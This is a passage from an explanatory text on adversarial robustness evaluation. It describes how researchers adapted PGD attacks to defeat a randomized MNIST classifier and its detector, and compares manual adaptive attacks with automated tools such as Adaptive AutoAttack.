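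They then compared the four terms and found that only one of them differed much between digits. Running PGD on that term alone, averaged over 100 random codes, reduced accuracy to below 5%. The detector caught only about 20% of these images. When they fixed the random codes and ran PGD until the image also fooled the detector, the attack succeeded on every image.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, though later tools automate part of the work. Adaptive AutoAttack, by Yao and colleagues, tries many combinations of losses and settings on each defence. Pintor and colleagues report that it beats AutoAttack but takes much more computation. Its search is limited to the options its designers gave it, whereas the attack on the MNIST classifier depended on someone noticing that one term mattered and that the output was random.

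An ordinary digit classifier has no detector or random component, so the attack needs less adapting. The evaluator can still tune the loss, the step size and the starting points, as Gowal and colleagues did on the Madry network.
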